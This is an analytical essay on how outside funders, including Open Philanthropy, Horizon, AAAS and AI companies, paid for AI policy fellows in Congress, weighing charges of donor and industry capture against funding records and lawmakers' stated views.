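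Others with ties to the foundation were publicly arguing for licensing. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, recommended it to the House Science Committee and in The Washington Post. He had also joined Anthropic's five-member Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. RAND said it had reviewed the position, which gave him no financial interest, for conflicts. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, also advocated licensing. Open Philanthropy had funded his work with a grant in 2020.

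Alstott's statement that the proposal aimed to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI creates a difficulty for Levine. Someone who fears that these systems could help a terrorist make a bioweapon will want fewer organisations to have them, and a licence that achieved this would leave the technology mostly with the companies that already had it. The critics were right that licensing could concentrate the industry. Venkatasubramanian went further and saw "an agenda to control the development of large language models". The email is compatible with that, but it fits the security explanation at least as well, and Alstott gave it openly to the Senate in September, when he testified about AI and biological threats.

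Congress never enacted the licensing regime. Schumer and his three partners, each of whom had a Horizon fellow in October 2023, did not recommend one in the AI policy roadmap they published in May 2024. This outcome weakens the claim that the network had taken over Washington, but it does not rule out that the network campaigned for licensing.

### Which dangers Congress hears about

Even if the foundation had no profit motive, that would not answer the charge of donor capture, because it clearly had priorities and spent heavily on them. According to Politico, the foundation gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million before the center's launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. RAND got a further $10 million in May 2023 for biosecurity, and the Center for AI Safety, which organised a public letter that month on the "risk of extinction from AI", had received $5.2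 million in late 2022. With RAND's April grant, the total is almost $118 million, about forty times the award for the first class of fellows. If Open Philanthropy's money was changing what policymakers in Washington worried about, the fellows were a small part of that effort.

Raji feared that this emphasis on extinction would distract lawmakers from present harms, including threats to copyright and privacy. Congress might not deal with both because, Venkatasubramanian said, there was a sense in Washington that "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention".

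Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesman, replied that the "analytic community can, and should" discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. This is a good answer for think tanks, which can hire more people when they get more money. But Congress has limited time, and a subcommittee that spends an afternoon on bioweapons can't use it to discuss biased hiring software. Levine said the foundation also funded AI policy groups that did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe, and the Georgetown centre pointed out that some of its researchers had emphasized present harms. Both statements support the foundation's defence, but without figures it is impossible to tell whether such work made up a large share of its funding.

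Fear of catastrophe may also have made Congress pay more attention to AI in general. After hearing Alstott and other witnesses, Senator Mitt Romney said their testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Such fear could make a senator more willing to regulate all kinds of AI, or it could make copyright seem trivial by comparison. Politico did not provide a count of hearings and bills on each subject before and after the foundation's network grew, which would help to show which effect was stronger.

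The article's evidence on whether the critics were outmatched is mixed. In late September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji had been at Schumer's closed forum that month, and Venkatasubramanian had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the year before. The critics had access to people in power, but Raji thought they were badly outmatched because the other side had more money and was "so homogenous in their ideology". She may well have been right about the money, though the article gave no budgets for the civil rights groups.

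Some effective altruists complained that the article held the movement's critics to a lower standard than its defenders. They objected especially to Venkatasubramanian summarising the case for worrying about AI as "Terminator, blah blah blah" and asking what its basis was, when the movement had published a great deal on that question. The article gave readers little indication that these arguments existed, though publishing many arguments for a claim doesn't make it true. Other effective altruists thought the concern about investments, board seats and a marriage was reasonable.

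Moskovitz's defence of his investment makes the charge of donor capture a little stronger. He said that it came from "the exact same place" as his nonprofit work, a concern about the safety and security of powerful AI. He was using both his investments and his grants to pursue a goal for how society should handle the technology. Many rich people do this. The Omidyar Network is also a billionaire's creation, and Venkatasubramanian compared the foundation's "playbook" to that of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. If every attempt by a donor to change the government's priorities counts as capture, so does a large part of philanthropy. The fellowships were different because the people the donor paid for worked inside the offices. A senator who meets a lobbyist knows whom the lobbyist works for, but may not think to ask who pays an aide in the senator's own office.

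### Where Horizon's money came from

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman and longtime chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the leading AI firms. He compared it to a hypothetical case in which the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group, had "some ostensibly arm's-length foundation" that paid for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

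Most people would want to know about such an arrangement even if they were promised that the foundation was independent. The comparison is less fair in another respect, since AIPAC exists to lobby Congress, while Horizon says it takes no policy positions. Skaggs's claim about motive is also hard to reconcile with the list of fellows that Open Philanthropy had put on its own website. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna make many of their grants, also lists the award for the first class on its site, in *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the plan had always been to set up a separate organisation with several funders.

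Tim Stretton of POGO was more concerned with what the fellows worked on. He wanted to keep them off issues in which their funder has policy interests, and to stop them from drafting laws or educating lawmakers on topics where their backers could conceivably gain. The first restriction is aimed at donor capture, and would keep a Horizon fellow off AI even if Moskovitz sold all his Anthropic shares. Such a sale might largely satisfy the second, which is aimed at industry capture. But Stretton overstated his case when he said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". A foundation was paying for these fellows, and Politico identified only one in Congress, Blumenthal's, as coming straight from an AI company.

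Levine would not tell Politico how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since the first $3 million, saying the number was "in flux" and depended on how many fellows and hosts chose to extend. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what portion of Horizon's current funding came from the foundation.

Tax records have since made it almost certain that all the money Horizon received in 2022 came from organisations tied to Open Philanthropy and its main funders. Horizon's return for that year reports $11,937,990 in contributions but does not name the donors. One schedule, which tests whether a charity has broad public support, shows how much its large donors gave in excess of 2 percent of its total support. For Horizon that excess was $11,599,230. Two percent of the total is about $238,760, so if Horizon had a single large donor, that donor gave the sum of the two figures,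 or $11,837,990. Grantable, a database of grants compiled from funders' tax filings, lists a gift of exactly that amount from Good Ventures. The remaining $100,000 matches a grant from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, an affiliate of the foundation.

A later Washington Examiner report, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, dated the $11.8 million gift to 2023, probably because Good Ventures Foundation's annual tax return, *Form 990-PF*, covers the twelve months to June 2023. Horizon already held $11.8 million in cash on 31 December 2022, so the money must have arrived by then. The Examiner also described the earlier $2.9 million as seed funding for Horizon, although it was awarded for the first class of fellows, not as a general grant. The two awards and the smaller grant total about $14.8 million.

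Levine's answer looks evasive given these figures. The gift from Good Ventures was at least nine months old when the article appeared, and nothing about it was in flux. In his defence, Politico had asked about spending on fellows, and the gift was general support that Horizon could use for other things. Zwetsloot could also say that the question was about current funding and that the mix of donors had changed since 2022. But Gass had signed the 2022 return on 12 September 2023, a month before publication, so Horizon could easily have given the 2022 figure.

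The Chronicle's account, published that November, gave little more detail. Zwetsloot did not say how much the foundation's launch grants were worth. The magazine named two other supporters. One, the Maurice Amado Foundation, gave $10,000 in 2023, according to Grantable, less than a thousandth of what Good Ventures had given. The other, the Lonsdale fund, does not appear under its own name in Grantable's list.

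| Year | Horizon's income | Horizon's spending | Largest gifts found in funders' filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11,937,990 | $222,005 | Good Ventures, $11,837,990; Open Philanthropy Action Fund, $100,000 |
| 2023 | $4,351,283 | $4,214,849 | Guardian of Angels Foundation, $125,000 |
| 2024 | $13,091,933 | $5,243,974 | National Philanthropic Trust, $7,527,232; Vanguard Charitable, $3,398,603 |

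Horizon began 2023 with net assets of $11.7 million and spent $4.2 million that year, including on its second class of fellows. Money from Good Ventures could have covered that spending almost three times over. Horizon also raised about $3.9 million in new contributions in 2023, according to Cause IQ, another database of charity filings, but Grantable identifies the source of only $140,000 of that. Both databases list a further $6.45 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which Grantable dates to 2022. That gift does not fit Horizon's own returns, because other known gifts account for all of its 2022 income and its total contributions in 2023 were less than $6.45 million. It is safer to leave the gift out until somebody explains the discrepancy.

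By 2024 the source of the money had become harder to trace. More than four-fifths of Horizon's income that year came from the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which both run donor-advised funds. In these funds, a donor pays money into an account at a charity and later recommends where it should go. The charity is legally the giver, so the filings name the charity, not the donor. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. This may be true, but outsiders can't check it, and these filings don't show how much Horizon still depends on Moskovitz and Tuna. According to fundsforNGOs, a fundraising website, Horizon also states that it accepts no corporate money. That would rule out payments from AI companies, but not from people who own shares in them.

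Skaggs's call for full disclosure is more persuasive for 2024 than for the period he was discussing. With some effort, readers could find out who paid for Horizon's launch, but the donors behind the larger donations of 2024 are not publicly identified.

In their defence, Levine and Zwetsloot also pointed to the older fellowships run by TechCongress and AAAS. But Horizon was helping to fund both groups. Cause IQ lists Horizon grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. Horizon's 2022 return shows no grants, so these probably date from 2023, when Good Ventures had provided most of the money Horizon had on hand.

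## December 2023: AI companies pay for a second group of Senate fellows

Politico's next investigation, Bordelon's *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported on 3 December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six AI fellows in the Senate. AAAS, which has sent scientists to Congress and federal agencies for 50 years, ran the new group and called it the rapid response cohort.

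AI companies gave money directly to this programme, whereas Horizon's critics had linked its fellows to the industry through investments, board seats and a marriage.

### A dinner in July

The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and was a strategic adviser to OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, Mundie, a longtime member of AAAS, asked its chief executive, Sudip Parikh, whether the next class of fellows had any focus on AI. AAAS assembled only one class a year, and Mundie warned that waiting until September 2024 would leave Congress with no specialists to advise it in the meantime.

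That was an exaggeration. Horizon, TechCongress and AAAS already had people on Capitol Hill who understood AI, including an AAAS mathematician who was helping Todd Young's office that same month. But they were few, and Parikh agreed to the plan.

AAAS then moved quickly. Laura Ahearn forwarded its call for applicants to a mailing list of linguistic anthropologists on 21 July (*Urgent*, 2023), at most three weeks after the dinner. Applicants had until 5 August, and the job was to start on 1 September. AAAS asked for expertise relevant to AI but defined this broadly, listing economics, psychology and political science as well as computer science. It also accepted people without the doctorate it normally requires, if they had enough experience. According to Oregon State University, 130 people applied for the six places.

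The law firm Akin announced the results on 5 September in *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) and wrote that the six were already at work. Politico dated the placements to October, but Akin's date fits better with Politico's statement that the programme took two months to conceive and launch.

The placements had been public for three months when Bordelon's article appeared, but neither the call for applicants nor Akin's notice had named a funder. Bordelon's main contribution was to report who was paying.

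Mundie had approached the companies himself. "I sent the note to my friends, many of my friends run these companies," he told Politico, adding that what they did with it was up to them. He also gave a "small amount" of his own money. He said he had acted entirely on his own initiative, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that he had not acted for OpenAI. Microsoft declined to comment.

Mundie may well have been telling the truth, but his account doesn't remove the concern about industry influence. Someone who advises both Microsoft and OpenAI could see AI policy much as they do without instructions from either. He had also proposed the subject, the timing and the focus on Congress before AAAS chose any fellows. But Politico did not report that he had asked for people with any particular view of regulation.

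### Six offices and two answers

The fellows went to three Democratic senators (Martin Heinrich, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Kelly of Arizona), two Republican senators (Mike Rounds and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana) and the Senate Banking Committee. Five of the six fellows had doctorates, and two had worked for large technology companies. Heinrich and Rounds, two of Schumer's three main partners on AI, already had Horizon fellows, so they now had fellows from both programmes. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* said Schumer's own office also had fellows, which Politico had not reported.

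The offices of Heinrich, Rounds, Cassidy and Kelly did not answer Politico's questions. A spokesperson for Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Banking Committee, said that he had long benefited from fellows with diverse backgrounds and would "always stand up to industry and special interests". The statement did not describe the fellow's work.

The Banking Committee placement was also sensitive because the committee handles export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and related technology abroad, chiefly to China. The Biden administration tightened those rules in October 2023, and Nvidia, one of the five donors, sells the chips they targeted. Politico did not report whether the fellow worked on export controls.

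An aide to Wyden was franker, saying that the senator "sets the policy direction of his office's tech work" but that congressional offices were badly underfunded and more money for staff "would reduce the need for fellowships". That is believable, but using fellows to make up for a lack of staff is in tension with the Senate's requirement that fellowships be mainly educational.

The fellow in Kelly's office, which did not reply, was Kiri Wagstaff. Her account of working on the Consumers LEARN AI Act is the clearest evidence of an outside-funded fellow helping with an AI bill. She told Oregon State University, where she taught computer science, that she attended hearings, assessed proposed bills from a technical standpoint and talked to federal agencies about where they needed resources or legislation. She also worked on aviation and commercial space because she had spent 19 years at NASA's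 Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

Her work on the bill doesn't show that the companies gained anything, since teaching consumers about AI neither clearly helps Microsoft nor threatens it much. She is also only one of six fellows, and the work of the other five is much less well documented.

### Who paid, and how much

AAAS told Politico that the five companies provided about 35 percent of the money. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest, including $150,000 from Horizon that Remco Zwetsloot described as "leftover general funds".

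This was unusual for AAAS. Its main fellowship programme, which placed about 270 other scientists and engineers across the federal government that year, gets most of its money from the government, science foundations and nonprofits. Julia MacKenzie, AAAS's chief program officer, called the arrangement for the AI cohort a "unique funding consortium". Google and OpenAI said they had never given to AAAS before. The five companies' gifts in 2023 went only to fellows who would advise Congress on AI, not to the broader programme.

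MacKenzie said the companies were not allowed to influence who became a fellow or where the fellows worked. Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI all said they had taken no part in selection, training or placement. These statements are consistent, and Politico found nothing to contradict them. Google, IBM and OpenAI also said they wanted to help Congress understand and regulate the technology. They may be sincere, though each would naturally prefer some regulations to others.

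The Senate's older restriction on working on a funder's issues applies to fellows paid primarily by one company, individual or industry. The five companies gave only 35 percent of the money, even counted together as one industry, so the fellows could probably work on AI under that rule. That could change if many of the individual donors had also made their money in AI, but Politico named only Mundie. The broader ban, which covers any outside funder, would be much harder to satisfy, although it may not have existed yet.

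Horizon almost certainly gave more than the average AI company did. If the five companies gave 35 percent between them, they gave an average of 7 percent each. That average would reach $150,000 only if the six one-year fellowships cost more than $2.1 million, or over $350,000 each, which is very unlikely. Moskovitz and Tuna had probably helped to pay for this cohort too, through Horizon.

AAAS ran another rapid response cohort in 2024–25. UC Santa Cruz (2024) announced that one of its neuroscientists, Dan Turner-Evans, had joined it and would work for the majority on the Senate appropriations subcommittee for energy and water. His concerns included bias, job losses, deepfakes and the energy that AI models consume, so he was not simply promoting the industry's views. The announcement did not name the cohort's funders.

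### TechCongress and its rules

Bordelon also looked at TechCongress, which had dealt with the problem of company money by no longer taking it. Its founder, Travis Moore, had been legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. About ten years before the article, Moore had to work out Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill and couldn't find anyone in Congress to answer his technical questions. He asked a big technology company instead, and felt "deeply uncomfortable" doing so.

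Moore modelled TechCongress on a long-running fellowship for health professionals, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*. Siegel Family Endowment's *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), an account by one of its funders, describes how Moore started taking meetings in January 2015, hoping for money by spring, but did not have enough until November. He raised only about $8,000 through crowdfunding, but the campaign led to a Washington Post profile that helped him reach the Ford Foundation and other large donors. According to Politico, the initial financier was LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. TechCongress was based at the think tank New America until it became independent in 2021.

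By December 2023 TechCongress had sent nearly 100 fellows to Congress, and Roll Call put the number at 140 in early 2026, with 16 more just starting. TechCongress now accepts no money from companies and lets no funder provide more than a quarter of its budget, according to TechCongress' *About Us*. Donors also have no say in which fellows it picks or where they work. It does accept some in-kind help. TechCongress' *Our Team* lists free legal work from the firm Wiley Rein and free use of Quorum's software for following legislation, and neither firm is an AI developer.

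The accounts for 2023 suggest that the 25 percent limit is realistic. Cause IQ's *Techcongress Foundation* lists income of $3.66 million and spending of $2.47 million that year. The largest listed gift, $615,000 from the Ford Foundation, would have been about 17 percent of income or just under 25 percent of spending. The next largest, $500,000, came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds, so a technology executive could in principle have been behind it. The ban on company money prevents Google from donating but does not exclude everyone who got rich from Google. Horizon's $240,000 was less than 7 percent of income.

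TechCongress is also wary of applicants with a single cause. Moore told Politico that it was "a red flag" when people wanted to work only on cryptocurrency or only on AI. This caution makes it harder for a donor's favourite issue to dominate a class of fellows. It could also exclude very good specialists, because someone who has spent ten years on machine learning may reasonably want to work only on AI.

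To place its fellows, TechCongress sends their names and biographies to offices in both chambers. The offices interview whoever interests them and make their own offers, as TechCongress' *How to host a fellow* explains. Fellows may also approach offices, and TechCongress' staff make introductions. An office that has just had a fellow usually can't host another the next year, because under the ethics rules fellows should not replace permanent staff.

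### Fellows with a company's name attached

At the other extreme, the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, a nonprofit linked to the group of Black members of Congress, had one technology fellow with Representative Barbara Lee of California and another with Representative Bennie Thompson of Mississippi. The first fellowship was "presented by" Google and the second by Facebook. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, said they had no influence over the choice of fellows or offices. The foundation and the caucus did not respond to Politico.

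Zach Graves, who ran the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology policy group, compared the branding to the logos on racing cars. He thought it was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical. The House Ethics Committee's manual supports his concern. It bars fellows from duties that benefit their sponsor even indirectly, which is a hard condition for a Google-sponsored technology fellow to meet. One advantage of the branding is that anyone who reads the fellow's title knows who the sponsor is. A visitor to Heinrich's office in November 2023 could not have identified the AAAS fellow's sponsor that way.

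| Programme | Who pays | Who selects the fellows | Who decides the placement | The payer's interest in AI bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Horizon, in 2023 mostly with money from Good Ventures | Horizon | Fellow and host agree on a match, with advice from Horizon | Wants attention to catastrophic risk; Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic |
| AAAS rapid response cohort | About 35 percent from five AI companies; the rest from foundations, nonprofits and individuals | AAAS | AAAS places the fellow with a Senate office, without the companies | Direct for the companies, whose products the bills would regulate |
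| TechCongress | Foundations and other nonprofits, including Horizon; no companies | TechCongress | The office makes an offer and the fellow accepts or declines | No company stake; foundations have their own priorities |
| Congressional Black Caucus Foundation | Google and Facebook sponsor one technology fellow each; amounts unknown | The foundation, according to the companies | The foundation, according to the companies | Direct for both sponsors |

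### Stretton, Graves, Kosar and Moore

Tim Stretton of POGO, who had already criticised Horizon, thought the AAAS cohort showed an improper level of industry influence. He said most people would be concerned if Bank of America or Chase "were funding staffers that worked on the Banking Committee". His comparison is fair about the donors' interest, since AI companies care about AI bills for the same reasons banks care about banking bills. It is less fair about control, because it leaves out AAAS, which chose the fellows and got most of the money from other sources. But plenty of people would still object if banks paid only a third of a staffer's salary and a respected charity made the choice.

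Graves shared some of Stretton's unease and called the reliance on fellows "suboptimal", especially when companies with a clear interest in the fellows' work paid for them. But he thought TechCongress and AAAS provided a valuable stopgap while congressional committees lacked their own expertise. Congress had closed its technology office in 1995 and was unlikely to spend much more on permanent specialists, so without outside fellows, committees would often have had no specialist.

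Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, doubted that the stopgap did much good. He said fellows usually leave within a year or two, so Congress never builds up lasting knowledge. Moore's own figures support this point, since two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could. TechCongress also states that over two-thirds remain in the public sector, but that includes many who go to federal agencies or elsewhere in government.

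Moore told the Siegel Family Endowment that a fellow who produces one unit of work in the first year can produce three in the second, nine in the third and 27 in the fourth. By this rule of thumb, one person who stays for four years produces 40 units, ten times as much as four people who each stay for one year. The real gap is surely smaller, but the reasoning explains why TechCongress stopped treating the fellowship as a temporary posting and began trying to get its fellows permanent jobs. In autumn 2023 Congress had just under 30 technologists on staff, and Moore wanted 60 by 2026.

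Moore disagreed more directly with Stretton about how fellows affect the balance of power. He said fellows can be "firmer checks on special interests" because they understand the technology. His story about Waxman's office supports this, since an aide with no expert in the office may have to ask the industry. He also cited the Senate Judiciary Committee, which held four hearings on technology in the two years before Facebook's chief executive testified in 2018 and had already held eleven in the Congress that began in 2023. But the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 could easily explain much of that increase.

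A better example is the House antitrust subcommittee's report on technology monopolies, which was highly critical of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. TechCongress lists the report among its fellows' work. A programme that started with a technology billionaire's money helped Congress investigate technology companies, though that doesn't prove that fellows paid by Google would be equally tough on Google.

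All four men would probably prefer Congress to employ its own experts, but they disagree about what an office should do until then. Stretton's objection is strongest when the office can get advice elsewhere, and Graves's defence when it can't. A useful test would be whether a fellow gives the senator arguments the funder would dislike, but nobody outside the office can see this.

### Which objections apply to every programme

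Turnover is a problem for all four programmes, whoever funds them. TechCongress makes it slightly worse by refusing to send an office two fellows in a row, because the office loses its specialist and then has to wait. Horizon's optional second year improves continuity but keeps the office dependent on outside money for longer. Every programme also gives senators skilled work for free, which weakens the pressure on Congress to hire people.

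The charge of donor capture could also be made against TechCongress, though Horizon's critics usually didn't take it that far. Ford and the other foundations behind TechCongress have views about what government should do. InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation*, a profile on a website critical of left-leaning nonprofits, describes Ford and New America as left-of-centre and objects to TechCongress' commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion. TechCongress tries to forestall such suspicions by stating that it takes no policy positions and has recently placed equal numbers of fellows with Republicans and Democrats. This is decent evidence against partisan bias, but weaker evidence against a bias that both parties might share. Horizon's problem was greater because it initially depended on one couple for funding and because of its first recruiting criteria.

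The narrower objection, that funders have a direct commercial interest, applies fully to the Google and Facebook fellows, partly to the AAAS cohort, and hardly at all to TechCongress. For Horizon, it depends on Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic and the other personal ties.

Horizon, which relied almost entirely on Good Ventures in 2022, would have exceeded TechCongress' 25 percent funding limit. The AAAS cohort would have broken TechCongress' ban on company money, although the average company gave only about 7 percent. Neither rule addresses turnover, and most fellows leave Congress even at TechCongress, which follows both.

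## From December 2023 to the end of 2024: the story widens from staffers to a movement

On 30 December 2023 Politico published Bordelon's *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington*. His earlier articles had mostly traced salaries and grants. This one covered effective altruism itself, including what its members in Washington believed and how they lived. He wrote that a "small army" of them was "dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approach the technology".

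Effective altruism had become a much bigger story since October because of the fight over Sam Altman's job. All the OpenAI directors who were not employees had connections to the movement, according to VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*, from January 2024. The same reporter had earlier interviewed Anthropic's head of security and two RAND researchers about protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and then discovered that all three had close ties to the movement. A follow-up in December 2023, VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, examined those ties.

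This kind of reporting is harder to check than reporting on grants and placements. Effective altruism has no official list of members, so people can disagree about who belongs to it. Knowing that an aide belongs also doesn't show what the aide did at work.

### Private lives and anonymous sources

Bordelon's passages on group houses, race and members' relationships could help explain how a group comes to think alike. Someone who lives with colleagues, and whose friends depend on the same donor, may hear few objections and find it risky to raise one. Deborah Raji had complained of such uniformity in October. Her other complaint was that the network neglected harms from existing systems. Race is relevant to that complaint because people whom facial recognition rarely misidentifies may find it easier to treat its errors as secondary.

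But none of this is evidence that a bill or a senator's opinion changed. Young staffers of all political views share houses in Washington and date people they meet through work. These passages could leave a reader disliking effective altruists without knowing much about their power.

An anonymous biosecurity researcher in Washington made the article's most quotable claim about influence, calling the movement's funders "an epic infiltration" in policy circles. The researcher had a good reason to stay anonymous, since Open Philanthropy is a large funder of biosecurity research and a critic might want its money one day. But readers can't tell whether this person saw the infiltration firsthand or had lost a grant to someone with better connections. The phrase is also a judgment, with no specific office or decision that anyone could check.

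Nancy Connell let Politico use her name, which makes her a better source than an anonymous one, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biosecurity research group, denied her account.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, defended working on risks that have no precedent. He has a point, because nobody can supply statistics on a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and governments prepared for nuclear war between superpowers without having seen one. But a lack of precedent also removes the usual check on exaggeration. If a forecaster overestimates the number of floods, people can eventually find the error in the records, but there is no similar record for human extinction.

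Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, defended the movement's sincerity. His defense is a decent answer to the charge of industry capture but does little to answer the charge of donor capture, because a sincere donor may push a cause harder than one who only wants money.

VentureBeat's January article shows how differently people outside the movement saw its reach. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, said officials had worked on AI risks long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles" and that nobody was duping them. His company, Gladstone AI, sold AI training and testing to the government, so he had his own reasons to take the risks seriously. Dan deBeaubien, who led AI research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, had barely noticed any influence the movement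 had in Washington. He knew of effective altruism but thought of it more as a group concerned with ethical AI.

Ian Bremmer, the president of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, made a better criticism. Once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, he said, "logically every other kind of risk pales into insignificance". His criticism doesn't depend on anyone being insincere or hiding a funder.

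### RAND and the executive order

Two weeks earlier, in mid-December, Politico had reported more direct evidence of influence. It said RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts for the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, and had worked especially on the section requiring developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), RAND said it had only provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and its spokesman described sharing research as part of its job. Open Philanthropy had given RAND another $10.5 million in October 2023, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Together with the April grant, which also appears in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships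 and Research*, this brought RAND's 2023 grants for work on emerging technology to $16 million.

Both grants let RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend the money. His choices included a policy training programme, a research fund and a centre for the study of China, and neither funder's grant page mentions the order. So the foundation's money supported an organisation that helped to write federal policy, but there is no sign that the foundation paid for particular clauses.

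In September 2024 Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made in testimony to Congress. This fits Politico's report, although the official had made them in public, weeks before Biden signed the order. Cruz weakened his case by wrongly calling Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies" and by listing Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic, a post VentureBeat reported he had left at the end of 2023. But he also pointed out that Matheny sat on Horizon's board, which linked the think tank to the fellowship more closely than a shared funder did.

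RAND's drafting is the clearest case of influence in Politico's 2023 coverage. But it took place in the White House and involved think tank staff, so it isn't evidence of what the fellows in Congress achieved.

### Whether repetition made the risk look settled

The December article's most serious claim about Congress was that funded staff had repeated the case for existential risk until it seemed settled. This could happen without anyone lying. A senator might hear about the danger from an aide, a think tank and a hearing witness, all paid by the same foundation. If they also know one another and have read the same papers, the senator may mistake one shared opinion for three independent ones.

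At the Senate hearing on AI and national security on 19 September 2023, two of the three witnesses came from organisations with large Open Philanthropy grants: Jeff Alstott of RAND and Dewey Murdick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Alstott told the senators that existing AI could help "non-state actors" carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics.

Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, from October 2023, described a channel of influence besides think tanks. This was the AI Policy Institute, a new group whose polling Axios, Vox and other outlets had picked up within two months. The group said it had met two dozen lawmakers. Its first donors were anonymous people in technology and finance, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was a separate effort or part of the same network.

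The third witness in September, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, fits the pattern less neatly. He had worked on AI at the Pentagon, and he too warned about biological weapons, but he argued from history, and his argument doesn't depend on AI ever escaping human control. He said the American programme in the Second World War needed about 4,000 people, while the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo got through many of the steps in the 1990s with a handful of trained staff, and that gene editing had since become much cheaper.

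The best evidence on the claim comes from the House Science Committee, where Politico had reported in October that a Horizon fellow was working. On 14 December 2023, six committee members, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST was setting up a federal AI Safety Institute and would fund outside research. The members wrote that findings in the AI safety field "are often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from answering expert criticism. They also noted "significant disagreement" over the field's scope and definitions and asked for a briefing on how the institute would spend its money, according to the House Science Committee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

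The letter supports half of the claim. "Self-referential" fairly describes a field whose members mostly cite one another, so repetition could pass for confirmation. But lawmakers on the committee had noticed the problem and were complaining about it two weeks before Bordelon's article appeared. The chairman and the senior Democrat both signed the letter, so the leaders of this committee, at least, did not seem to consider the risk settled.

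### What lawmakers thought

Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who chaired the September hearing, and Mitt Romney, its senior Republican, were alarmed about AI before the testimony began, although Romney's remark about the fright in his soul makes it sound as if the witnesses had frightened him. The hearing record, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), shows that he called himself "more terrified about AI" than hopeful in his opening statement. Hassan said before the testimony that she was more focused on the downsides. A month earlier, at an event in Utah, Romney had described AI as more of a threat than an opportunity, the Deseret News reported.

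This doesn't rule out earlier persuasion. Romney said that senators had received many briefings from "luminaries in the technology community", and he joked that at 76 he could barely use his smartphone, so he was obviously relying on other people's judgment. He also mentioned several ideas that advocates of strict regulation were promoting, including expert testing before release and tracking where powerful chips go. Hassan went further, wanting all AI hardware eventually to run only "fundamentally safe systems". Somebody had given them these ideas, but Politico listed no Horizon fellows or members of AAAS's rapid response cohort in either senator's office.

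Hassan also said that Congress had paid considerable attention to many of AI's dangers but less to catastrophic ones. She had a reason to say this, since she was justifying her own hearing, but her description is almost the opposite of the critics' complaint that talk of catastrophe had pushed everything else aside.

Mike Rounds is a better test because his office had both a Horizon fellow and an AAAS fellow. He told Politico that he feared an AI-enabled biological attack, one of the network's main concerns, but he opposed heavy restrictions on American companies. If the fellows were meant to persuade him to support strict regulation, they failed. They may have contributed to his fear of an attack, but he worked on national security and could easily have acquired it elsewhere.

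Cory Booker was unconvinced by the warnings about existential risk. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the House, grew more cautious about regulating AI, the opposite of what the critics feared. In 2023 he said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI, called for regulation, and signed the Center for AI Safety's public statement on extinction. By May 2024 he was a co-chair of the House task force on AI and told Politico that perhaps people should be scared, "but I would need something beyond that to do legislation". He wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent.

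| Lawmaker | Outside-funded fellow reported by Politico or Axios in 2023 | Position on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mitt Romney | None | Already more afraid than hopeful in August 2023 |
| Maggie Hassan | None | More focused on the downsides; wanted safety built into AI hardware |
| Mike Rounds | Horizon and AAAS | Feared a biological attack; opposed heavy brakes on US companies |
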